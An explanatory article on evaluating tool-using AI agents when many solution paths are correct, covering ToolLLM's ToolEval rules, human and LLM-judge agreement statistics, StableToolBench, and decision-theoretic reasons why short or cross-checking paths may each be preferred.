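# Why human experts disagree about which tool-use solution path is better, and how to evaluate agents when many paths are correct

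## What a solution path is, and why one request has many correct ones

An AI agent that uses tools is a language model connected to outside programs. Each request the agent sends to one of these programs, such as a search, a database lookup or a booking, is a tool call. A solution path, which many papers call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of tool calls and messages by which the agent handles a user's request. A request usually has more than one successful path, so comparing agents requires a rule for judging different paths that succeed. Such a rule is hard to find because human experts often disagree about which of two paths is better, as the ToolLLM project reported in 2023.

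### One request, call by call

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a car from home to the airport for tomorrow's flight, with pick-up at seven and the same kind of car as last time. The user gives the flight number but not the home address, the terminal or the kind of car, so the agent has to look up all three before it can book.

| Step | Tool call | What comes back | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the saved address "home" | 14 Mill Lane | read |
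| 2 | Look up the flight by its number | Departs 10:40, Terminal 2 | read |
| 3 | Fetch the user's latest ride | Six-seater | read |
| 4 | Create a ride: 14 Mill Lane to Terminal 2, 07:00, six-seater | Order number | write |

The path ends with a message telling the user that the car will come at seven. At each step, the agent could either send a message, which would pass the turn to the user, or make a tool call, which might change the state of the world or return an observation, and then carry on. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice for conversational agents in general. Because the agent sees each result before it picks the next step, a path can branch. If the flight lookup had shown a cancellation, booking the car would have been a mistake.

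The first three calls only read data, while the fourth writes data by creating an order. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a test for ride-hailing agents from the company Didi, divides its 26 tools in the same way. Eighteen read data such as saved addresses, flight information, past orders and travel time estimates. The other eight write data to create, confirm or cancel a ride, change its destination, or set a reminder.

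Developers can record this distinction in software too. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them label a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as idempotent, meaning it is safe to call again with the same arguments. Setting a ride's destination to Terminal 2 is an idempotent write because repeating it leaves the order unchanged, whereas creating the ride twice sends two cars. The labels are only hints, and a developer can get them wrong. If a tool has no label, the standard's cautious default is that it writes, may destroy something, and is not safe to repeat.

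### Where the other paths come from

Steps 1 to 3 do not use one another's results, so the agent can take them in any order. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *EnvFactory* system builds practice environments for agents, give this as a reason why there is often more than one correct execution. The order matters when one call needs what another returns. In their hotel example, the booking tool requires a hotel's internal identifier, which users are unlikely to know, so the agent has to call a tool that lists hotels first. Step 4 above likewise has to wait until the agent has the address, terminal and car type.

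Tools can also stand in for one another. If the user is at home, the agent could read the phone's current location instead of the saved address. *CIPO* (2026), a paper on training small models to choose tools, instructs an LLM judge (a language model that grades paths) to accept functionally equivalent tools. Equivalence is a matter of degree. When Keren and colleagues measure the distance between two sequences of tools, they add 0.33 for swapping a tool for one with a similar function, 0.66 for a less similar tool of the same kind (both read, or both write), and 1 for a tool of the other kind. Their example of a similar function is a search for direct flights and a search for flights with one stop, though a traveller who refuses to change planes would not accept that swap.

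The agent could also have asked the user "Which terminal?" instead of looking up the flight. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes training a mid-sized agent with a pipeline that deliberately generates several candidate paths for one user goal, through different tool choices, actions or clarification turns.

The arguments inside a call can also vary. To find the latest ride, the agent may request the last order or the last ten, and either result will contain the answer. Xu and colleagues mention such a "limit" parameter as one that can vary between equally valid executions.

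Retries add more correct paths. An agent may search for a place under one spelling, find nothing, and succeed with another. *CIPO* instructs its judge not to penalise repeated calls by themselves, since they may be attempts with different parameters. That seems right for lookups, but it would be a poor rule for calls that create orders.

Finally, the agent may run optional checks. Before booking, it might estimate the travel time at seven in the morning to make sure the user will reach Terminal 2 in time. The user did not ask for this estimate, and on most mornings it does not affect the booking.

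### How many paths there are

If a booking needs three independent lookups first, an agent can do them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders. Five lookups give 120 orders, and eight give 40,320.

Dependencies between calls limit the number of correct paths. The travel-time estimate, for example, needs both the address and the terminal. With the estimate included, four unconstrained calls would have 24 orders, but the estimate comes after both of the calls it needs in only a third of them, which leaves 8. Since the estimate is optional, the agent has 6 paths without it and 8 with it, or 14 in all. If either of two tools can supply the address, there are 28 paths. If the agent can also request one, five or ten past orders, there are 84, all of which send the same car to the same door at seven.

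Repetition removes the ceiling. Go back to the three plain lookups and allow the agent to repeat any of them. The number of sequences of *n* lookups in which each of the three appears at least once is

3ⁿ − 3 · 2ⁿ + 3

The first term counts every sequence of *n* lookups. The second subtracts the sequences that omit a particular lookup, for each of the three lookups. The last adds back the three sequences that repeat a single lookup throughout, because the second term subtracts each of them twice. For *n* = 3 the formula gives 6, as before. For 4, 5 and 6 it gives 36, 150 and 540. Because *n* has no maximum, the number of correct paths is unlimited. If a test stops the agent after a set number of steps, the number is finite but can still be large. With at most six lookups, 732 paths lead to the same booking.

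All this assumes that a repeated lookup is harmless, which is true only if nothing else changes in the meantime. An agent that reads the address forty times may lose the last six-seater to another customer. "Correct" is also a low bar, since nobody would call the forty-lookup path good. Still, because so many paths are correct, it is hard to write down the right answer in advance. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls as "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate.

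### Succeeding, and succeeding in a better way

The outcome of a path is its final answer and the changes it made in the world. The process is which calls the agent made, in what order and at what cost. Anthropic defines outcome more narrowly, as the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

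Whether a path succeeded depends mostly on its outcome. A designer can fix a target state in advance (one order, this address, this terminal, seven o'clock) and compare it with the state of the database when the agent stops. Keren and colleagues point out that this final-state check accepts any path that leads to the target, but overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

Sometimes success also depends on the process. Anthropic's sample test for a customer-service agent requires both a processed refund and a call that verifies the customer's identity. An agent that refunded the right person without making that call would fail despite the correct outcome. Such rules can usually be written down beforehand, so success is still a yes-or-no question. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

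When two successful paths leave the same final state, that state doesn't show which path is better. The four-call path above is a short path, which stops as soon as it has an adequate answer. A longer path might also estimate the travel time and look up the flight again just before booking. This is a cross-checking path, which makes further calls to confirm what earlier calls returned. A user in a hurry might prefer the short path, while a user who once missed a flight might prefer the cross-checking one. Han and colleagues argue against a general rule favoring either shorter or longer paths. Repeated questions and avoidable revisions burden the user, but an agent that checks travel times to several pick-up points before booking is more likely to respect the user's constraints than one that guesses.

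People often confuse the two questions, which can distort a measurement. For example, a study might ask annotators which of two paths is better when one path failed outright in half of the pairs. If they agree on 95% of those pairs and on 60% of the pairs in which both paths succeeded, the study would report 77.5% agreement, which describes neither half and looks reassuring mostly because people recognise failure.

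### Measuring agreement between two people

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same item independently give it the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each mark the better path in 100 pairs, without seeing the other's choices. Every pair contains a short path and a cross-checking path, both successful.

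| | Ben prefers the short path | Ben prefers the cross-checking path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers the short path | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ana prefers the cross-checking path | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They match on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so the percentage agreement is 70%, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Ana picks the short path 60% of the time and Ben 70% of the time. If their choices were independent, both would pick the short path in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both would pick the cross-checking path in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, for a chance agreement of 54%. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of agreement statistics, sets out the same calculation for any two-by-two table.

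Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.35. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains that the top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Ana and Ben achieved roughly a third of that maximum. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance would give.

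Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most pairs. This is known as the kappa paradox, and it appears when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick the short path in 95 of 100 pairs, but never prefer the cross-checking path in the same pair. They agree on 90 pairs, but chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Because of this paradox, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa values from different studies cannot be compared reliably. Readers also need the percentage agreement and the balance of labels to interpret kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance, extends the correction to more than two annotators, graded scores and missing labels.

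A low kappa also doesn't show why two people disagree. If Ana always prefers the short path and Ben always prefers the cross-checking one, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0, so kappa is 0. If both toss coins, they agree about half the time, and kappa is still close to 0. Observed agreement separates these two extremes, but real annotators have some firm preferences and make some guesses. Showing the same person the same pairs some weeks later can help distinguish the two. This measures a separate quantity, the reliability of one rater over repeated observations (Geijer et al.). If Ana reverses half of her own choices, she has no stable preference that could explain her disagreement with Ben.

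## The first report: what the ToolLLM authors saw and how they scored paths

The observation that experts disagree about solution paths comes from ToolLLM, a project led from Tsinghua University to teach openly available language models to use tools. Qin, Liang and colleagues first described the project in *ToolLLM* (2023), then expanded the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference (2024). They mention the disagreement in a few sentences of an appendix, which also lists the rules of ToolEval, the automatic evaluator that chose between paths. Those rules favour one side of the disagreement.

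### Requests without users, and two ways to search for a path

The project's dataset, ToolBench, is built from APIs listed on RapidAPI, an online marketplace. An API is an interface through which one program can call another. Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs, discarded those that failed, responded slowly or returned useless output, and kept 16,464. These belong to 3,451 tools, since one tool can have several APIs. A film database, for example, might have one for searching by title and another for listing genres.

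ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) wrote the requests. The team picked a few APIs at a time, showed the model their documentation and three examples written by people, and asked it to invent requests that would need those APIs. This produced nearly 200,000 requests, some of which few people would make. One example request in the instructions to ChatGPT is for cat facts and basketball news to help name a newborn cat after Kobe, plus a hotel in Houston for a party to celebrate the birth. It is unclear how many cat facts would be enough, and there is no real user to ask, so an expert comparing a path that fetched one fact with a path that fetched ten has to decide.

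ChatGPT also produced the paths. In each round it wrote a thought, chose an API, filled in the parameters, and received the real API's response. It could end a path by calling one of two extra functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up".

The team compared two ways of searching for a path. ReACT, an existing method, follows a single line of attempts, so after an early mistake the model may get stuck in a loop, for example by repeating a faulty call. The team's own method, a depth-first search-based decision tree (DFSDT), lets the model abandon a branch that looks hopeless, return to an earlier point, see what it has already tried there, and try something different. It follows one branch to the end before starting another, because a single valid path is enough.

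A classical depth-first search would also rank the possible next steps before choosing one. Ranking *n* candidates with a language model takes on the order of *n* log *n* model calls. The team found that the first candidate usually ranked highest, so it skipped the ranking. If the model never backtracks, DFSDT does exactly what ReACT does.

The team trained ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, on 126,486 requests paired with paths found by DFSDT. In tests with ChatGPT as the agent, DFSDT had a pass rate of 64.8% against 40.2% for ReACT, and a win rate of 64.3% against ReACT's paths. Tree search uses more model calls, so in a separate comparison the team also let ReACT start again until it had used as many as DFSDT. The pass rate was 35.3% for a single ReACT attempt, 44.5% for repeated attempts and 63.8% for DFSDT. More searching clearly improved these scores, but what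 the improvement means depends on how ToolEval awarded passes and wins.

### The remark about experts

The team decided against writing a reference path for each test request because RapidAPI's tools change over time and the team considered the number of potential paths infinite. In the 2023 version, Qin and colleagues explained that each step combines a thought, an API and its parameters, so the space of possible decisions is "infinite by nature". Some of that variety is trivial, since two paths with identical calls count as different if their thoughts are worded differently. But the airport booking in the previous section had dozens of correct paths that differed in their calls.

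In the appendix to the 2024 version of ToolLLM, Qin and colleagues call the evaluation of tool use "far more intricate" than that of dialogue, because each request may have infinite "correct" paths. In their initial investigations, they were surprised to find that "even human experts often disagree with each other" about which path is better, so agreement was relatively low. They suggest that one expert may prefer a path that uses a few APIs to reach the answer quickly, while another may prefer a path that tries all the APIs to cross-check specific information.

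ToolLLM doesn't say how many experts took part, who they were, what instructions they had, how many pairs they compared, or whether both paths in each pair had succeeded. It also gives no agreement figure, so "relatively low" could mean 75% or 55%. The explanation for the disagreement is even less well supported than the observation. It starts with "for instance" and describes what an expert "may" prefer, which sounds more like an illustration than a tally of the reasons experts gave.

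The team released one figure for agreement between people, which is not in the conference paper. For an early version of ToolEval, the team collected four human preferences on each of 600 pairs of paths, and the annotators agreed with one another 83.54% of the time. That doesn't seem low, but these annotators may not have been the experts mentioned in the remark. Many of the choices may also have been easy, because the pairs came from agents that failed many requests. The remark is a reason to look for disagreement, but it doesn't show how much there is.

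### When a path passes

ToolEval uses ChatGPT as an LLM judge. For the pass rate, the judge first has to decide whether the request is solvable, meaning that at least one of the available tools could help. It then applies these rules:

| Request | How the path ends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | The final answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | The answer is incomplete or a refusal, although the tools returned valid information | Fail |
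| Solvable | The answer is incomplete or a refusal, after the agent tried all the APIs and got nothing valid | Pass |
| Solvable | The agent gives up after trying all the APIs extensively and getting nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | The agent gives up after trying only a few APIs, or after getting valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | The judge cannot tell whether the answer resolves the request | Unsure |
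| Unsolvable | The agent gives up, refuses, or resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | The agent invents a success | Fail |

Suppose two agents can each call five weather services, all of which are down. The first agent tries two services before giving up, and the second tries all five. Neither user gets a forecast, but the first agent fails and the second passes, so the verdict here depends only on how many services each agent tried.

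This rule is defensible, because an agent shouldn't lose marks when a service is offline, and an agent that stops after two services can't know that the other three are down as well. But it means that the 64.8% pass rate for DFSDT can include requests the agent never completed, as long as it tried thoroughly enough before giving up. That gives DFSDT an advantage, since it is built to keep trying.

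The rules also don't cover an agent that tries a few APIs, gets nothing useful and then refuses in a final answer instead of formally giving up. The judge has to decide such cases without a rule, which is one reason to run it more than once. Qin and colleagues collected at least four verdicts on each path and took the majority. The project's later instructions, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, use seven.

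### Which of two passing paths wins

For the win rate, a passing path automatically beats a failing one. The judge compares two paths only if both passed or both failed, and it can answer win, lose or tie. Qin and colleagues gave it six criteria, without weights.

For example, in the booking from the previous section, the short path makes four calls to four APIs. The cross-checking path, which adds a travel estimate and a second flight lookup, makes six calls to five APIs.

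| Criterion | What counts as better | Result for the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Information richness | A significantly richer answer; similar answers that suffice tie | Tie, or cross-checking path if its answer includes the travel time |
| Factuality | A more accurate account of what the agent did and what failed | Tie |
| Reasoning | A more detailed reason for failure, if the request remains unresolved | Does not apply |
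| Milestone | More milestones reached | Tie, unless the judge counts the travel estimate |
| Exploration | More potentially useful APIs attempted | Cross-checking path, 5 to 4 |
| Cost | Fewer redundant calls, if both paths use the same number of APIs | Does not apply, because 5 is not 4 |

The short path can't win on any of the six criteria. Its one advantage is making fewer calls, which doesn't matter under the cost criterion if the other path uses an extra API. The repeated flight lookup therefore doesn't count against the cross-checking path.

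If the long path drops the travel estimate but keeps the second flight lookup, both paths use four APIs, so the cost criterion applies and the short path wins. ToolEval's rules therefore reward an agent for checking with a different tool and penalise it for checking again with the same one. This is odd here, because a second lookup could reveal a late cancellation, which would matter more to the traveller than a travel estimate.

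ToolEval's written rules therefore favor the expert who likes cross-checking. That expert "extensively tries all the APIs", and under the rules an agent that gives up on a solvable request passes only "after trying all the APIs extensively". This may have been sensible for ToolBench, where ChatGPT wrote the requests to require several APIs and an extra search used few resources. But whether an extra call is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would harm the user, which can't be judged from an invented request for cat facts. An expert who prefers the short path would disagree with ToolEval's verdicts even if the judge applied every rule perfectly.

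It is less clear how much the exploration criterion affected the published results. DFSDT won 56.9% of its comparisons with ReACT and tied 14.7%, and counting each tie as half a win gives the reported 64.3%. Many of those wins were automatic. The share of pairs in which only DFSDT passed, minus the share in which only ReACT passed, must equal the 24.6-point gap between their pass rates. If ReACT never passed a request that DFSDT failed, DFSDT had automatic wins in 24.6% of pairs and needed this share of the remaining 75.4%:

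(64.3 − 24.6) ÷ 75.4 = 52.7%

If instead the two methods passed or failed independently, DFSDT won 38.8% of pairs automatically and lost 14.2% automatically, so it needed to win 54.2% of the rest to reach its overall win rate. The truth is probably between these two cases, since a request that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. On this rough estimate, DFSDT's paths won only 53% or 54% of the comparisons the judge made, and nearly all of its lead came from passing more often.

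So either the exploration criterion had little effect, or something offset it, or the judge was too erratic to apply it.

### What 80.3% agreement with people means

To validate ToolEval, Qin and colleagues took the solution paths of four combinations of model and method on 300 test requests each. People labelled paths as passes or failures for ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4, all with DFSDT. They labelled preferences for only one comparison, ChatGPT with ReACT against ChatGPT with DFSDT. ToolEval matched the human labels on 87.1% of pass-or-fail verdicts and 80.3% of preferences, and the team took this as evidence that it was a credible substitute for human evaluators.

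ToolLLM doesn't report Cohen's kappa, but its other figures allow a guess. The three DFSDT agents had an average pass rate of about 67.5%. If people passed the same share, chance agreement would be 56%, and 87.1% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.71. For preferences, the same method gives about 0.57 if annotators had to choose a winner, and about 0.66 if they could also call a tie. These values would be respectable if the compared paths were similar in quality.

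ReACT and DFSDT differed by more than 24 points in pass rate, so in many of the pairs one path probably passed and the other failed. The 80.3% agreement therefore mixes success and preference, the two questions separated in the previous section. The true split is unknown, but if such pairs made up half of the sample and people agreed with 95% of the automatic verdicts on them, agreement on the other half would be about 66%.

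A later study, *ToolPlanner* (2024), supports this reading. It also used a ChatGPT-based win rate, and checked it by showing two crowd workers the final answers of competing systems on 100 test cases. It reports that whether a solution passed significantly affected both the win rate and the human evaluation. ChatGPT and the human evaluators sometimes disagreed when GPT-4 failed to use a tool and then asked the user for more parameters. ChatGPT might accept that response as reasonable, while people might not.

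The judge's 80.3% agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with one another, because a judge can hardly match people more closely than they match each other. In the early version of ToolEval, the judge agreed with people 80.21% of the time, only about three points less than people agreed among themselves. The conference paper does not report a human agreement rate to compare with its 80.3%.

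An independent check found the judge much less accurate. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had three people label a sample of the judge's decisions and treated their labels as the truth. The GPT-3.5 judge was right on about 65% of 100 verdicts on whether a task was solvable, 68% of 50 verdicts on whether an answer solved the task, and 56% of 50 comparisons between paths. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80%, 74% and 78% on the same three tests. With only 50 comparisons, the true figure behind the 56% could plausibly be anything from the low forties to about 70%, but that is still well below 80.3%. *StableToolBench* doesn't report how often the three annotators agreed with each other, so some of the judge's "errors" may have been reasonable preferences that the annotators didn't share.

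### What StableToolBench changed

Guo and colleagues, including several of ToolLLM's authors, wanted to know why ToolBench results were hard to reproduce. ToolLLaMA with DFSDT had a published pass rate of 57.0% on one group of requests, but only 34.0% when they ran it again. One cause was that only 44.4% of the marketplace's APIs still returned a successful response.

The judge was another cause. They ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests three times each with the single-line method and tree search. The judge labeled 23, 29 and 40 requests unsolvable in the single-line runs and 68, 59 and 54 in the tree-search runs, although whether a request is solvable shouldn't depend on how the agent searches. As they describe the calculation, an unsolvable request counted as a pass regardless of the answer, which is more lenient than the published rules. The average pass rate rose from 34.0% to 50.7%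 with tree search, while the average number of solved requests rose only from 18.3 to 19.7. They concluded that verdicts about the requests contributed more to the gap than the answers did.

This experiment took place in February 2024, when many APIs were already broken, so it doesn't prove that the original 64.8% was inflated in the same way. It does show that agents could score much higher without giving users more answers.

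The win rate also varied between runs of the same system. Against the first single-line run, the other two single-line runs won 46.5% and 53.0% of the time, and the three tree-search runs won 54.0%, 48.0% and 56.0%.

StableToolBench changed four things:

- **Tools.** Agents get a stored response if one exists, then a response from the real API if it works, and otherwise one that GPT-4 Turbo makes up from the documentation.
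- **Requests.** Three models voted in advance on which requests were solvable. This left 765 of the original 1,100, the same for every agent.
- **Pass rate.** The new "solvable pass rate" depends on whether the answer solves the request, so a verdict of "unsolvable" can no longer produce a pass.
- **Judge.** GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 for both metrics.

Under the new "solvable win rate", a solved request still beats an unsolved one, and the judge still decides all other cases. Guo and colleagues don't mention any change to the six criteria, so the criteria still seem to favor exploration.

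Tree search still did well under the new system, raising the older ChatGPT model's pass rate from 46.6% to 63.0%, with a win rate of 64.7%. The same arithmetic as before suggests that it won about 58% to 63% of the comparisons not decided by success, more than under the GPT-3.5 judge. A better judge may have applied the exploration criterion more consistently or detected that the answers were better. With GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, however, tree search raised the pass rate from 53.1% to 60.6% while the win rate slipped from 71.3% to 70.2%. An agent can evidently solve more requests without producing paths that a judge prefers more often.

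### ToolEval in 2025 and 2026

The original evaluator is now hard to use. In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 33 tool-use benchmarks and couldn't fit ToolBench into their common framework. The code was outdated, RapidAPI updates had broken connections to the tools, and ToolLLaMA needed more than an hour per request on average. They also noted that StableToolBench supported only models from the LLaMA-2 generation or earlier. According to Ecosyste.ms, ToolBench's code was last updated in May 2025, and 161 issues were open a year later.

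Old scores are also hard to compare with new ones. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on training agents from failed branches of search trees, used ToolEval's revised pass rate for a supplementary test and reports that absolute pass rates "depend heavily on the specific GPT version". Two papers can therefore report different pass rates for equally good agents only because they used different GPT versions as judges.

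StableToolBench has kept parts of ToolEval in use. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (February 2026), a paper on planning tool calls in layers, still uses the 765 solvable requests and the win rate against GPT-3.5 with ReACT. In 765 comparisons per model, the judge declared 84 ties for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 16 for Qwen2.5-7B and only one for ToolLLaMA-7B. The win rate counts each tie as half a win, so it does not show how often the judge declared a tie.

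StableToolBench's developers have moved away from comparing paths. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a version with a specially trained tool simulator, keeps the solvable pass rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, and adds a score for whether the final answer completes the request. The model that computes this score sees only the request and the answer. In a check based on 77 samples, it matched the labels of two human annotators 88.3% of the time. The developers argue that users ultimately need the answer and that how the agent reaches it is "less important". This avoids choosing between the expert who likes short paths and the expert who likes cross-checking, but it gives the same score to an agent that verified its answer and an agent that reached it by luck.

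## Decision theory: when a short path is better and when a cross-checking path is

An agent that checks its answer deserves more credit than one that is right by luck only if the check was worth its price. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can be used to work this out from the price of a call, the chance of a wrong answer, and the loss a wrong answer would cause.

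### The cost of a path

The simplest model adds the price of the calls to the loss the user can expect from mistakes:

expected cost = cost of the calls + chance of a wrong answer × loss from a wrong answer

A check is worth making when it reduces the expected harm from errors by more than the burden of the extra calls. Suppose a short path makes one call and leaves a 5% chance of error, while a cross-checking path makes three calls and leaves a 1% chance. The two extra calls reduce the chance of error by 4 percentage points, so the cross-checking path is better if an error is worse than making 50 extra calls.

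| Loss from a wrong answer | Short path | Cross-checking path | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 | 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.1 | Short |
| 50 | 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 | 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.5 | Neither |
| 200 | 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11 | 3 + 0.01 × 200 = 5 | Cross-checking |

The two extra calls cost 2 and lower the chance of a wrong answer by four percentage points, so they break even when a wrong answer causes a loss of 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50. Two experts can correctly rank the paths in opposite orders if they assume different losses. One imagines a user who is idly curious about a flight's terminal, puts the loss at 10, and prefers the short path. The other imagines a traveller who will miss the flight if the answer is wrong, puts the loss at 200, and prefers the cross-checking path.

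Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, derive the same rule for a program that decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. The program should add the next tool if the expected gain in task value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least λ, the amount of task value that one unit of cost is worth. In the example, λ is 1 divided by the loss. The extra calls gain 0.04 ÷ 2 = 0.02 per unit of cost, so they are worth making when λ is 0.005 (a loss of 200) but not when it is 0.1 (a loss of 10).

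Evaluating one call at a time can make an agent stop too early, though. Suppose a flight leaves from one of two terminals, and each of three independent sources gives the wrong one 5% of the time. If the first two sources disagree, the agent can't tell which is wrong, so the second call by itself leaves the error at 5%. The agent needs a third call to break the tie, and the majority of three sources is wrong only 0.7% of the time. An agent that evaluated each call separately would never make the second. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their program to compare stopping now with the best of all the longer options. An agent that reads each result as it arrives needs the third call only when the first two disagree, which happens 9.5% of the time, so it averages about 2.1 calls for the same accuracy.

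All this depends on the sources being independent. If all three copy the same airline's feed, the extra calls add 2 to the expected loss and correct nothing. Extra calls can also make answers worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 entities with and without a web search. Searching improved 154 of the 350 descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 48 of the 150 that were already good. Two experts may therefore agree on the loss and still disagree about how much a check lowers the error, which is a factual question that measurements could settle.

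### What a check is worth in advance

The decision theorist Ronald Howard gave the general form of this argument in 1966 with the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing with a piece of information than without it. *ToolGate* (2026), which trains a controller to screen an agent's proposed calls, cites Howard for the rule that an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in performance exceeds the cost.

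So information has no value if it cannot change the decision. In the airport booking, an estimate of the travel time is useful if the agent would warn the user about a tight connection. If the agent would book the car for seven regardless of the estimate, the call is wasted, although ToolEval's exploration criterion could still reward it.

The value of information also limits how much any check can be worth. A perfect check would remove the entire 5% chance of error. If the loss from an error is 10, a perfect check is worth 0.5, which is less than one call costs, so the expert who imagines the curious user can reject every check, however accurate it is. If the loss is 200, a perfect check is worth 10.

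The same reasoning applies to asking the user questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to agents that ask for clarification whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because a threshold that suits a guessing game may be too low for medical diagnosis. Their agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort in answering it. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including flight booking.

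*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) shows how much penalizing lookups can change a ranking. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,000 factual questions and could look each one up first. A correct answer earned 1 point without a lookup and between 0.1 and 0.65 points with one, depending on the question.

| Policy | Questions looked up | Correct answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
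| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Weigh confidence against cost | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The policy with the most correct answers earned the fewest points. Few real users would give up at least 35% of an answer's value to avoid one lookup, so the result illustrates the rule but provides little evidence about what people want. Still, a benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank these three policies differently from one that also deducts points for lookups.

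### Judging a check after the fact

Most worthwhile checks look wasteful once the answer is known. Suppose there are 100 requests, each wrong answer causes a loss of 200, and the checks never overturn a right answer. The first call is right in 95 cases, and the two extra calls confirm it. They correct a mistake in four cases and leave a wrong answer in one. The extra calls cost 200 in total and prevent losses of 800, so they are worth making. Yet a grader who reads the paths one by one will find that the extra calls changed nothing in 96 cases, and will praise the short path for its efficiency in the 95 where the first call was right.

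Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, including how each turned out, and rate matters such as the quality of the thinking behind each decision. The students tended to show the bias even though they knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a later replication, explains that an unbiased judge would consider only what the decision-maker could have known at the time.

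LLM judges also rely on the outcome. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) varied the evidence that judges saw when they scored agents' paths. Revealing the outcome substantially changed how well the judges told paths apart, whereas showing them a reference solution or hiding all the raw tool outputs had little effect. Hiding the outcome can prevent this reliance, but it requires a capable judge. Without seeing the outcome, a judge with 32 billion parameters added information beyond what the outcome and the cost already showed, but four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added none that was detectable.

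A scoring formula can also rely on hindsight. Wu and colleagues calculated the best possible score for each model by running it with and without search and keeping the better result for each item. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.94 under this ideal policy, which searched for 39% of the items. They call the ideal an upper bound, since no agent can see both results before choosing. Part of the gap may also be luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and keeping the better of two attempts would raise the score even if searching did nothing. An evaluator who treated 39% as the correct search rate would penalise agents for not using information they couldn't have had when they chose.

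### Stopping at a good enough answer

The model so far assumes that someone knows the error rates and the loss. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, starts from the objection that people usually don't have this kind of information. Simon describes a chooser who first sets an aspiration level, which is the least that would be satisfactory. The chooser then examines the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. This became known as satisficing.

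Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. A rational seller would choose $25,000 over $16,000 if both offers were available at once, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. In an appendix, Simon shows that a seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers should set the acceptance price equal to the expected proceeds of waiting. Feng and colleagues use the same comparison of stopping with continuing. A seller who doesn't know the probabilities starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers arrive.

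A short path is satisficing in this sense, since the agent stops at the first adequate answer. A cross-checking path can also be satisficing, but with a higher aspiration level, such as "two sources agree". Simon suggests that this level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. So an expert used to fast, free tools might routinely demand a second source, while one used to slow, paid tools might consider that excessive.

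Which approach is more rational depends on how much the chooser can know. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing is typically worse than optimising when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, but can outperform more complex strategies when people can't list the possible outcomes. An evaluator with thousands of logged calls to a flight database can estimate its error rate and calculate whether another check is worthwhile. For a tool released last week, checking once with another source may be as good a rule as any.

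### Slips, missing facts and different values

Experts may rank two paths differently because one of them made a slip, the question left out something they needed to know, or they value different things.

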